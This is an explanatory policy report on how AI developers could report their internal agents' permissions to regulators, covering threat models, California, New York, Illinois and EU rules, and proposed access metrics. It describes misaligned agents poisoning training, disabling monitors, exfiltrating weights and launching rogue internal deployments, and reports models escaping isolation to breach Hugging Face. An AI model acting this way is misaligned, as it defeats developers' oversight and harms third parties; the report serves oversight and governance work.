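# Reporting AI Agents' Access Inside AI Developers to Regulators and Auditors

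## What access do AI agents have inside AI companies, and why report it?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a computing cluster. The companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, use agents in their own research. Some of these agents can change the code that trains the next model, start experiments, or edit the software that monitors other agents. People outside the companies see little of this. Since 2025, researchers have proposed that developers tell regulators and auditors more about it. Some proposals call for figures on what agents have permission to do, how often they do it, and how much of it a person approves or reviews.

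Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company also sells that model.

### A day's work and the permissions it needs

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Agents can now help with each step. In an invented but ordinary case, a researcher asks an agent whether a new batch of practice problems would make a model better at mathematics. The agent reads the existing training code, writes a script that adds the problems, and starts a small training run on the company's cluster. It watches the run and restarts it when a machine fails. Then it compares the new model's test scores with the old one's, writes up the result and proposes a change to the shared training code.

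The agent may also pass parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work. Agents' work also extends beyond small experiments. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug Codex's own training run.

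Every step in the invented case needs a permission, which is something a computer system allows the agent to do. Read permission lets an agent open a file, such as the training code. Write permission lets it change the file, and execute permission lets it run something, such as a job on the cluster. This division follows Apollo Research's primer on internal deployment, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which describes its own categories of permissions as imprecise.

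Approval, the authority to let a change take effect, should be listed separately from these. When Stix and colleagues wrote, good practice was for a human engineer to review and approve AI-written code, and they expected the speed of AI coding to strain that arrangement. If an agent can both write and approve a change, no person has to check it before it reaches the live system. Duration also matters. A company can grant a permission for one task and then withdraw it, or give the agent standing access, which it holds all the time.

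### Training, weights and the code that checks

How much a permission matters depends on what lies behind it. Three kinds of system matter most.

Training infrastructure is the code, data and computing clusters used to build new models. An ordinary error, such as a script that feeds the wrong data into a training run, can waste the run or leave a flaw in the finished model. A misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could plant such a flaw on purpose. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do it: poisoning the artificial data a model learns from, tampering with its practice tasks, or corrupting the training code. It warns that the damage could compound over time and escape detection. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls this compounding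 a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation of agents inherits the misalignment of the agents that built it and is more capable than they were. A full cycle is still a hypothesis.

Another danger is that an agent able to start jobs on a company's clusters might start copies of itself there without anyone knowing. Acharya and Delaney call this an "internal rogue deployment" in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*.

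Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A careless agent might save the weights where too many people can open them, and a misaligned agent might send them out of the company. Delaney and colleagues treat weights leaving the company as a separate kind of harm because the developer can't control an outside copy. Whoever holds it can train away the model's safety behaviour and run it without the original safeguards. An agent needs only read access to the weights to cause this harm.

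The last kind of system is the code that evaluates or monitors models. Evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. A monitor is software, usually another AI model, that reads agents' activity and flags what looks harmful. A bug in an evaluation can let an unsafe model pass, and a bug in a monitor can stop it from flagging harmful activity. A misaligned agent could introduce either bug deliberately. Pistillo and colleagues write that the developer then does not learn that the new model is misaligned, and uses it with safeguards that are too weak. A company would also rely on evaluations and monitors to notice tampering with training or the theft of weights, so an agent that can alter these systems may be able to hide damage done elsewhere.

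Most of this literature is about deliberate harm. Delaney and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from their guide, though they call them important. Permissions matter in both cases, because a system that accepts an agent's change does so whether the agent intended harm or made a mistake.

### Access, capability and autonomy

Capability is what a model can do, and developers estimate it with tests. Autonomy is how far an agent works without human steering. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report whether their agents generally run without steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Access is what the company's systems let the agent view or change. An agent that works all night inside a sealed test environment has a lot of autonomy but very little access. An agent with an administrator's password that acts only when an engineer prompts it has extensive access but little autonomy.

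Suppose a model wrongly concludes that a monitor raises too many false alarms, and writes a one-line edit that makes the monitor skip long sessions. If the model can only read the monitor's code, the edit is just a suggestion, which a researcher can reject. If the model can change the live monitor and approve its own changes, the monitor stops checking long sessions. The model, its mistake and its benchmark scores are the same in both cases.

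Capability tests cannot replace information about access. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about internal models into means, motive and opportunity. Capability tests fall under means, while permissions fall under opportunity, along with monitoring and security. In their scheme, harm requires all three, and an access figure alone cannot show whether an agent would misuse its permissions.

Access also matters because of what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Letting agents take significant actions without human review may increase the oversight needed, with no guarantee that actual oversight will increase too. Companies still have good reasons to allow it. Stix and colleagues point out that wider access may help a system with difficult tasks and bring a competitive advantage, though it also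 broadens the risks and makes oversight harder. Restricting access is an incomplete answer because an agent that cannot reach the code or the cluster is not much use for research.

### Why testing before release comes too late

Much early safety policy focused on public release. A developer would test a model for dangerous abilities, and perhaps let outsiders test it, before customers could use it. In January 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that these tests were not enough. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares release testing with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products whose main danger is to the consumer. A powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company.

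METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its release. First, thieves may steal the weights, and a later pre-release test does little about that. Second, employees may misuse the model, and a test that comes after internal use cannot prevent earlier misuse. Third, agents may pursue unintended goals during internal use or even training, when they could sabotage research or copy out their own weights. METR thought pre-release testing was likely necessary, but it also wanted earlier tests, better internal monitoring and security, and more disclosure, though it noted that transparency sometimes weakens security.

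AI companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. They also say that this internal-only period has recently shortened. That does not weaken the case for reporting, because internal risk continues after release while the company keeps using the model, often with wider permissions than any customer has. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues reject definitions that limit internal deployment to models available only inside the developer. They define it by task instead, asking whether the model does "privileged" work such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure.

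Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, described the same territory in April 2025. Apollo Research distinguishes three layers of internal deployment:

- **Lower safeguards.** Internal systems may run with weaker restrictions than public ones and with wider permissions. Stix and colleagues consider the case of a system able to read, change or run its own weights, training or oversight mechanisms, or those of its successors.
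- **Privileged access.** Some people, and some AI systems, can use the model before the public can. The group might be the whole company, chosen teams or a few executives.
- **Privileged application.** Those users put the model to valuable work, from answering questions to replacing entire teams.

The second label, "privileged access", can be misread because it means access to the model, whereas the proposals to report agents' access concern what the model itself can access. Apollo covers the model's own access under the first layer. Apollo's account was openly speculative, and Stix and colleagues wrote that no public evidence supported claims about what internal systems could access.

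For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using non-public information supplied by the companies. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information.

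### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never intended to release, running under reduced safeguards. No test tied to a public launch would have covered that model.

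Outsiders also want more reporting because of the order in which people learned of the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and made its involvement public a day later. Yet a team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Citing the company's technical account of 26 August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

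The incident strongly supports giving outsiders visibility into agents' access, but it is weaker support for simply counting permissions. OpenAI had not granted the agents the access they used, so a list of granted permissions would have wrongly shown them as isolated. Data on the access agents actually used would have been more accurate, if someone had been collecting it in May.

### The main proposals, 2025–2026

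In most of the following proposals, access is one item in a wider account of internal use, and none of them is limited to access figures.

- **January 2025:** METR called for tests before widespread internal use, stronger internal monitoring, and disclosure of how developers manage the risks of models they have not released.
- **April 2025:** Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed rules on who may use internal systems, dedicated oversight bodies, and the sharing of critical information with selected government agencies.
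- **2025:** Acharya and Delaney recommended that the US government gain more visibility into internal AI systems through expanded evaluations.
- **March 2026:** Chan and colleagues set out 14 metrics of AI research automation, one of them a list of the actions agents may take at each level of human approval.
- **April 2026:** Charnock and colleagues listed what developers should disclose about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of internal models.
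- **April 2026:** Delaney and colleagues wrote a common template for internal-use risk reports, with agents' permissions among the evidence.
- **November 2026:** Pistillo and colleagues, again at Apollo Research, proposed that a US federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), set a minimum reporting standard for the review and decision-making that companies hand over to agents.

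## What must developers already report about internal use?

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would have required some AI developers to report to the federal government every quarter. It covered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or holding very large computing clusters. They would have described their training activities, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. Training alone would have triggered the duty, so a developer would have had to report on a model even if it never meant to sell it. The rule was meant to carry out an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau issued a final rule.

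The binding rules now come from US states and the European Union. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU expects developers to describe how they use their models, including for work on other models. Neither the California nor the New York law mentions the permissions of AI agents, so a company can comply with both without reporting any access metrics to either state.

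### Why release is a poor trigger for reporting

Duties under product-safety law usually begin when a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found this pattern to different degrees in the California and New York laws, the EU's rules and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. If duties begin when a developer "deploys" a model or "places it on the market", a model that never leaves the company may not trigger them. Internal use can also lack a clear launch date, because staff can go from trying out an agent to depending on it without a formal release.

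The Senate bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But its ban on deploying non-compliant models doesn't cover internal use, because it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper add that an agency can't request material from a company it doesn't know is covered. A developer could therefore run a powerful model internally for years, in breach of the duty to cooperate, without the agency ever finding out.

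Even laws that cover internal use can leave regulators with outdated information. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. If the company judges each change too small to report, the regulator hears nothing until the next scheduled summary. An agent's permissions can grow unreported in the same way. An agent that could only read the training code in January may be able to approve changes to it by March, after several small grants of access that each looked reasonable.

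Regulators also depend on the company for nearly everything they know about an internal model. Users, journalists and competitors notice when a public model misbehaves, but outsiders learn about an internal one when the company reports on it, an employee speaks up, or something goes badly wrong.

Kwon and Casper published their paper in January 2026, before New York had settled its final text and Illinois had passed its law. The text of the provisions supports some of their criticisms more than others.

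### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the training of any earlier model the new one builds on, so a company can't escape the law by briefly retraining a frontier model for internal use. Apart from incident reporting, the duties on internal use apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

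SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer uses needs no such report. However, a large developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company.

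The company must then send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring regular reports on internal agents.

Kwon and Casper's main complaint about scope is that the California Legislature never defined "extensively", which leaves it unclear when development becomes regulated use. But the word appears only in the item on reviewing safeguards, not in the duties to manage internal-use risks and send summaries. A company therefore cannot withhold a summary by arguing that its internal use is not extensive.

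The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. A developer that uses its best models only internally and sells very little could have revenue below $500 million, and it would then not have to provide a framework or summaries, however many agents it ran. It would still have to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, the incident would count only if the damage reached the law's catastrophic scale, or if the model had deceived its developer to get past the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

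The main weakness for access reporting is that a summary may leave out agents' permissions. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if it could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law does not specify what an assessment of these risks must examine. A careful company would include permissions, because an agent's chance of evading control depends partly on which systems it can change. Another company might omit them and write only that its models lack the necessary abilities. Both could submit a summary, and Kwon and Casper point out that the state receives no underlying data to check either one.

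Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can pursue. For the smallest company in the "large" category, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Failing to comply with one's own framework is a violation, so a promise in the framework that no agent may approve its own changes to a monitor would be enforceable. Materially false or misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk are also violations, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. These rules still give readers some reason to trust access figures that a company volunteers, though they also give a cautious legal department a reason not to publish them.

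### New York

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's SB 53, but the differences matter more for access reporting than the similarities. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed in December 2025 to changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the two side by side. Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

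The computing and revenue thresholds and the topics that a framework must cover are the same as California's. Large developers will send their summaries of internal-use assessments to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The usual interval is again three months, but a company needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

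The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State, which Kwon and Casper call a significant limitation. It probably matters little for a model sold to the public, which will have customers in New York. It matters more for a research model that a company trains and uses elsewhere, and internal reporting is most useful for models of this kind. The new office or the courts would have to decide whether having a few engineers in Manhattan brings such a model within the law.

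Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California has no equivalent requirement. The statement gives the company's owners, addresses and contacts, which partly addresses Kwon and Casper's point about agencies that do not know whom to ask. It does not describe the models the company runs internally or what those models can access.

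The New York text leaves out agents' permissions, as California's does, but the New York State Legislature provided a way to add them. The new office may make rules to implement the law, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Figures on agents' access seem to fit that description. A company might object that a power to "consider" requirements is not a power to impose them, but that reading would be odd in a section on rulemaking authority. California's Office of Emergency Services has no express power to prescribe what a summary must contain. SB 53 expressly allows it to make rules only about federal standards for incident reporting. New York could therefore probably ask for access figures without a new statute, while California would probably need one.

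### Illinois

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the California and New York laws. Before it was signed, Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* noted that it would apply even if only part of a developer's activity takes place in Illinois.

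Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large frontier developers must send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. The developers' frameworks must also address risks from internal use. The legislative summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) does not list agents' permissions among the framework topics.

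Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit, beginning in 2028 at the earliest. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks the developer's compliance with the Act and assesses its internal controls. This partly answers Kwon and Casper's complaint that nobody verifies what companies submit. But a compliance audit can test only whether developers meet their existing duties, so if the law lets a summary omit agents' permissions, an auditor may find the summary compliant without telling the state anything about agents' access.

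Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a technology vendor, lists a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its disclosure statement.

### The European Union

The EU's rules are harder to interpret because they combine a binding law, the AI Act, with a voluntary code. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet those duties. Providers that do not sign the code must show their compliance in some other way.

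The Act may not cover purely internal models, since its provisions on general-purpose models refer to "placing on the market". Kwon and Casper think it covers most of them. They rely on a recital, a passage that explains the Act's articles. Under it, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use". On this reading, the Act would cover a new model once its developer connects it to a code editor and a computing cluster and sets it to work. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper do not think this exemption covers work that speeds up a company's commercial products. No court has tested their argument, and Delaney and colleagues write only that the EU framework "arguably" addresses internal use.

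Measure 7.1 of the Code requires a signatory to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report describing how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The American states do not require this description. The AI Office could learn from it that a company's model reviews the activity of other agents, but not necessarily whether the same model can edit the monitor's code. Delaney and colleagues also point to Measure 7.3, which requires a description of security mitigations, and to an appendix on insider threats that expressly includes sabotage by models and models copying themselves out of the company.

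Commitment 8 requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks at each level of the organisation, give those people adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. This would help an outsider find the executive answerable for an agent's conduct, but the commitment does not require signatories to specify which decisions agents may take.

The Code comes closest to regulating access in its rules on when providers must re-evaluate a model or update its Model Report. As Kwon and Casper explain, Measure 7.6 lists "access to additional tools" as an example of a change that can require an updated report. Measure 1.2 also ties new evaluations to changes in a model's affordances, meaning the tools and systems through which it can act. New permission to start jobs on a training cluster could plausibly qualify under either measure. But the provider decides whether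 a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety, so a series of small grants of access may never trigger an evaluation or an update. No American state law treats a change in access as a reason to report.

A Model Report is due when a provider places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a model used only internally, the AI Office will mainly see the company's general safety framework, which the Code itself calls a "high-level description". This seems inconsistent with their earlier argument, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report should be due as well. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the research model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. It would owe the AI Office a description of how it used a model like that only if internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

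The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far above any fine in the state laws. The Commission could presumably also demand information about agents' permissions. But Kwon and Casper warn that such powers work only when a regulator knows what to request and from whom. A standard list of access metrics would help the Commission know what to request.

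| | Who is covered | What must be reported on internal use, and to whom | Penalty | Agents' permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** (in force) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, to the Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation | Not named |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (in force 1 January 2027) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | Summaries, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | Not named, but the office may consider further reporting requirements |
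| **Illinois, SB 315** (enacted 2026) | Closely follows California and New York | Summaries, to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Includes $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement | Not among the listed framework topics |
| **EU, AI Act and Code of Practice** (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the Code binds only signatories | Description of the model's use, including work on other models, to the AI Office; doubtful for models never marketed | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No figures required, but new tool access can trigger an updated report |

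### Bills, recommendations and voluntary commitments

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026 as one part of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Pistillo and colleagues still described it as a proposal in November.

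The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would define a large frontier developer as one that, over three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold may not. A laboratory with almost no revenue would still fall outside the category because a developer must meet both tests.

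The bill would require a large developer's framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments to decide "whether to internally utilize" a model. It drops the states' word "extensively", which removes the ambiguity that troubled Kwon and Casper. But its list of framework topics lacks the state laws' separate item on managing internal-use risk and on models that circumvent oversight. The list does not mention agents' permissions either.

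Two other provisions could reach them indirectly. The bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks. California and New York set no such minimum, according to Delaney and colleagues. The requirements could include that every framework state what agents may do without human approval. The bill also defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the states do. Loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights would both count, even if nobody was injured. An agent that used access it should not have had would therefore be much more likely to appear in an incident report.

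Large developers would also be audited annually, and licensed private verifiers would assess the largest. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative George Whitesides proposed a separate bill in August 2026 on monitoring self-improving AI.

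California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November 2026. Pistillo and colleagues report that the agency recommended requiring developers to disclose automation levels similar to those Anthropic has published voluntarily. The levels run from AL0, where AI plays no part in a research task, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. No state body has come closer to endorsing regular figures on agents' work, but the recommendation has no legal force. Automation levels also do not measure what agents can access. Two companies could each report that AI leads a quarter of their research, while one confines its agents to a sealed test cluster and the other lets them change the code that trains its next model.

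The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Internal controls might well include limits on what agents can reach, and an auditor might well ask about those limits, but no regulator could fine a company that declined to answer.

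### One federal law or several state laws?

According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their authority in areas such as consumer protection and the protection of minors. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules and to regulate without undermining innovation.

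The argument for a single federal office has some merit. California gives a developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York gives it 72 hours. Each state has its own agency, and New York and Illinois have their own disclosure statements. Several small offices would each need staff who can understand technical reports on internal agents, and a single federal office could concentrate that expertise. California and Illinois accept similar reasoning within their own borders, since SB 53 and the Illinois law both override local AI rules.

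The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, reporting on the earlier draft, quoted Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling federal preemption a "non-starter", and noted that activists on both left and right have sought far-reaching state rules. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported in October 2025 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a different proposal, a ten-year block on state AI regulation, "too blunt". Unlike that block, the FRONTIER Act would replace state rules with federal duties, so his objection does not necessarily apply to it.

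The patchwork argument for federal preemption is also weaker for reports on internal use than for incident reports. The three states ask for much the same summary at the same default interval, and a developer could probably send nearly the same document to all of them. Uniform rules would therefore save it little work. The risk is that a federal law could displace the state summaries without requiring an equivalent. Anyone who wants agents' access reported should check what a federal bill would replace those summaries with before deciding whether to support preemption.

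California, New York and Illinois already let developers satisfy some state duties by meeting equivalent federal ones. In California and New York this covers only incident reporting, so the internal-use summaries would continue. Illinois extends it to catastrophic-risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Pistillo and colleagues propose one federal standard that companies could apply in state filings, federal filings, or confidential reports sent straight to the government.

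## Which measures of agent access could be reported?

Any state or federal reporting standard needs a list of measures. Researchers published several such lists in 2026, but they mostly proposed describing agents' permissions, with few figures.

Chan and colleagues' metrics include an "AI permission list", which records what agents may do at each level of human approval, so it isn't a ratio. They consider it one of the most feasible ways for a company to start tracking oversight, though someone must define the actions of interest, collect the permissions from every team and keep the list current. Most of their other metrics track how far AI has taken over research, using measures such as benchmark scores, staff surveys, researcher headcount and computing's share of research spending.

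Delaney and colleagues treat permissions as evidence of opportunity. They ask at what privilege level agents can run commands or change code, within what limits, and whether agents can raise their own access. They also request approximate counts of employees and contractors at each tier of access, but not of agents.

Charnock and colleagues offer 15 example disclosures, which address permissions under prohibited uses, such as putting code into production autonomously or using computing clusters. They would prioritise four of the 15. Three are descriptions of the worrying behaviour a company monitors for and its planned responses, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models, and its safety mitigations. The fourth is a figure, the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. They gave lower priority to the number of internal deployments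 running at once.

Pistillo and colleagues propose more measures that a company could express as numbers, mainly on review and decision-making. For permissions, they suggest tracking what agents can do with experiment computing, training runs and evaluation suites without human approval. They support this suggestion, and the view that an agent's autonomy helps determine how much oversight it needs, by citing *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues from the research organisation RAND.

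Counting agents by permission comes from ordinary computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes "least privilege" in its catalogue of security controls, meaning that each user or program gets only the access its task requires. The catalogue also covers reviewing who holds privileges and logging their use, and in 2026 NIST began to address how organisations should identify and authorise AI agents. The measures labelled "security practice" in the table apply these practices to agents. They are illustrations, and none of the four lists above contains them as ratios.

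| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Write access** | Agents able to change training code (or weights, or monitoring code) | All agents that ran in the period | Access-control records | Security practice |
| **Standing access** | Sensitive permissions with no end date | All sensitive permissions that agents hold | Access-control records | Security practice |
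| **Privileged actions** | Agents' actions on listed sensitive systems | Thousands of agent-hours | System logs | Security practice |
| **Discretionary computing** | Computing time agents may commit without approval | All computing time for experiments | Cluster quotas and job records | Pistillo and colleagues, who set no denominator |
| **Reviewed changes** | Changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviewed | All changes to the training pipeline | Code-review records | Charnock and colleagues |
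| **Prior approval** | Privileged actions that a person approved beforehand | All privileged actions | Approval records and system logs | Security practice |
| **Overridden proposals** | Planted bad proposals that people reject | All planted bad proposals | Controlled tests | Pistillo and colleagues |
| **Limits bypassed** | Cases in which an agent exceeded its authority | None (a count with descriptions) | Incident records | Chan and colleagues; Pistillo and colleagues |
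| **Defects** | Sampled agent outputs that have a defect | All sampled outputs with the same level of review | Review and incident records | Chan and colleagues |
| **Flaws missed** | Planted flaws that neither monitors nor people catch | All planted flaws | Controlled tests | Pistillo and colleagues |
| **Time to fix** | Time from action to flag, plus flag to review, plus review to fix | None (a duration) | Monitor and incident logs | Pistillo and colleagues |

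### Permissions agents hold

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents in a 30-day month, and 20 of them can change the training code. The share of agents with write access is 2%. But those 20 run for 600 hours each, while the other 980 average about 18 hours each. Agents with write access therefore account for 12,000 of about 30,000 agent-hours, or about 40%.

Both figures are correct. The first suggests that write access is rare, and the second that much of the company's agent work is done by agents that could alter its next model. Counting sessions would give an even lower figure than the first. If each of the 980 agents without write access opens ten sessions in the month and each of the 20 with write access runs one long session, agents with write access account for 20 of 9,820 sessions, or 0.2%.

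The share of agents with write access can also fall while the exposure stays the same. If the company adds 1,000 read-only agents to answer staff questions, the share drops from 2% to 1%, but the same 20 agents can still change the training code. Agent-hours have a weakness too, because an agent may spend most of its time reading and do its damage in a single edit. A report should therefore give both the number of agents with write access and their share of agent-hours, so that the company can't publish only the more flattering figure.

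A company can calculate the same figures for monitoring code and model weights, though for weights it should also count agents with read access. It should also report how much the groups overlap. If 2% of a company's 1,000 agents can change the training code and 2% can change the monitors, these might be 40 different agents or the same 20. If they are the same 20, each could plant a flaw and disable the software meant to catch it. The two percentages alone would not show whether the company keeps these powers apart, a practice security engineers call "separation of duties".

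The data for these figures would come from access-control records, which show what administrators granted. Some agents can do more than the records suggest. Delaney and colleagues' question about agents raising their own access is therefore important for the count, because an agent that can give itself write access belongs in the numerator even if it has never done so. The same goes for an agent that can start another agent with wider permissions. If an agent works through a researcher's login, the records may show only the researcher, so a company needs a separate identity for each agent before it can count agents reliably.

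A company could lower the reported share of agents with standing access without reducing any agent's access. In the example, 15 of the 20 agents might hold write access permanently while the other five receive it for a single task, making the standing share 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. The company could bring this down to zero by giving every permission an eight-hour limit and having a script renew it automatically. Counting the hours each agent holds a permission would show that access had not fallen.

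A permission list avoids many of these difficulties. For example, a statement that no agent may approve its own change to a monitor doesn't require choosing a denominator. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar list of the decisions a company reserves for people, such as approving a large training run, deploying a model internally or shutting down agents. They note that it's unclear which decisions companies commit to reserving. Neither list would show how often agents use their permissions.

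### Permissions agents use

A privileged action is one that changes, copies or starts something on a system listed as sensitive. Editing training code, copying weights or changing a monitor's settings would count. If the agents in the example took 600 such actions during the month's 30,000 agent-hours, the rate would be 20 per 1,000 agent-hours.

The main weakness is that very different actions count the same, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a comment and switching off a monitor. An agent that saves its work in many small edits will also appear to do more than one that makes a single large edit. Breaking the total down by system would at least let a reader separate changes to monitors from changes to experiment scripts.

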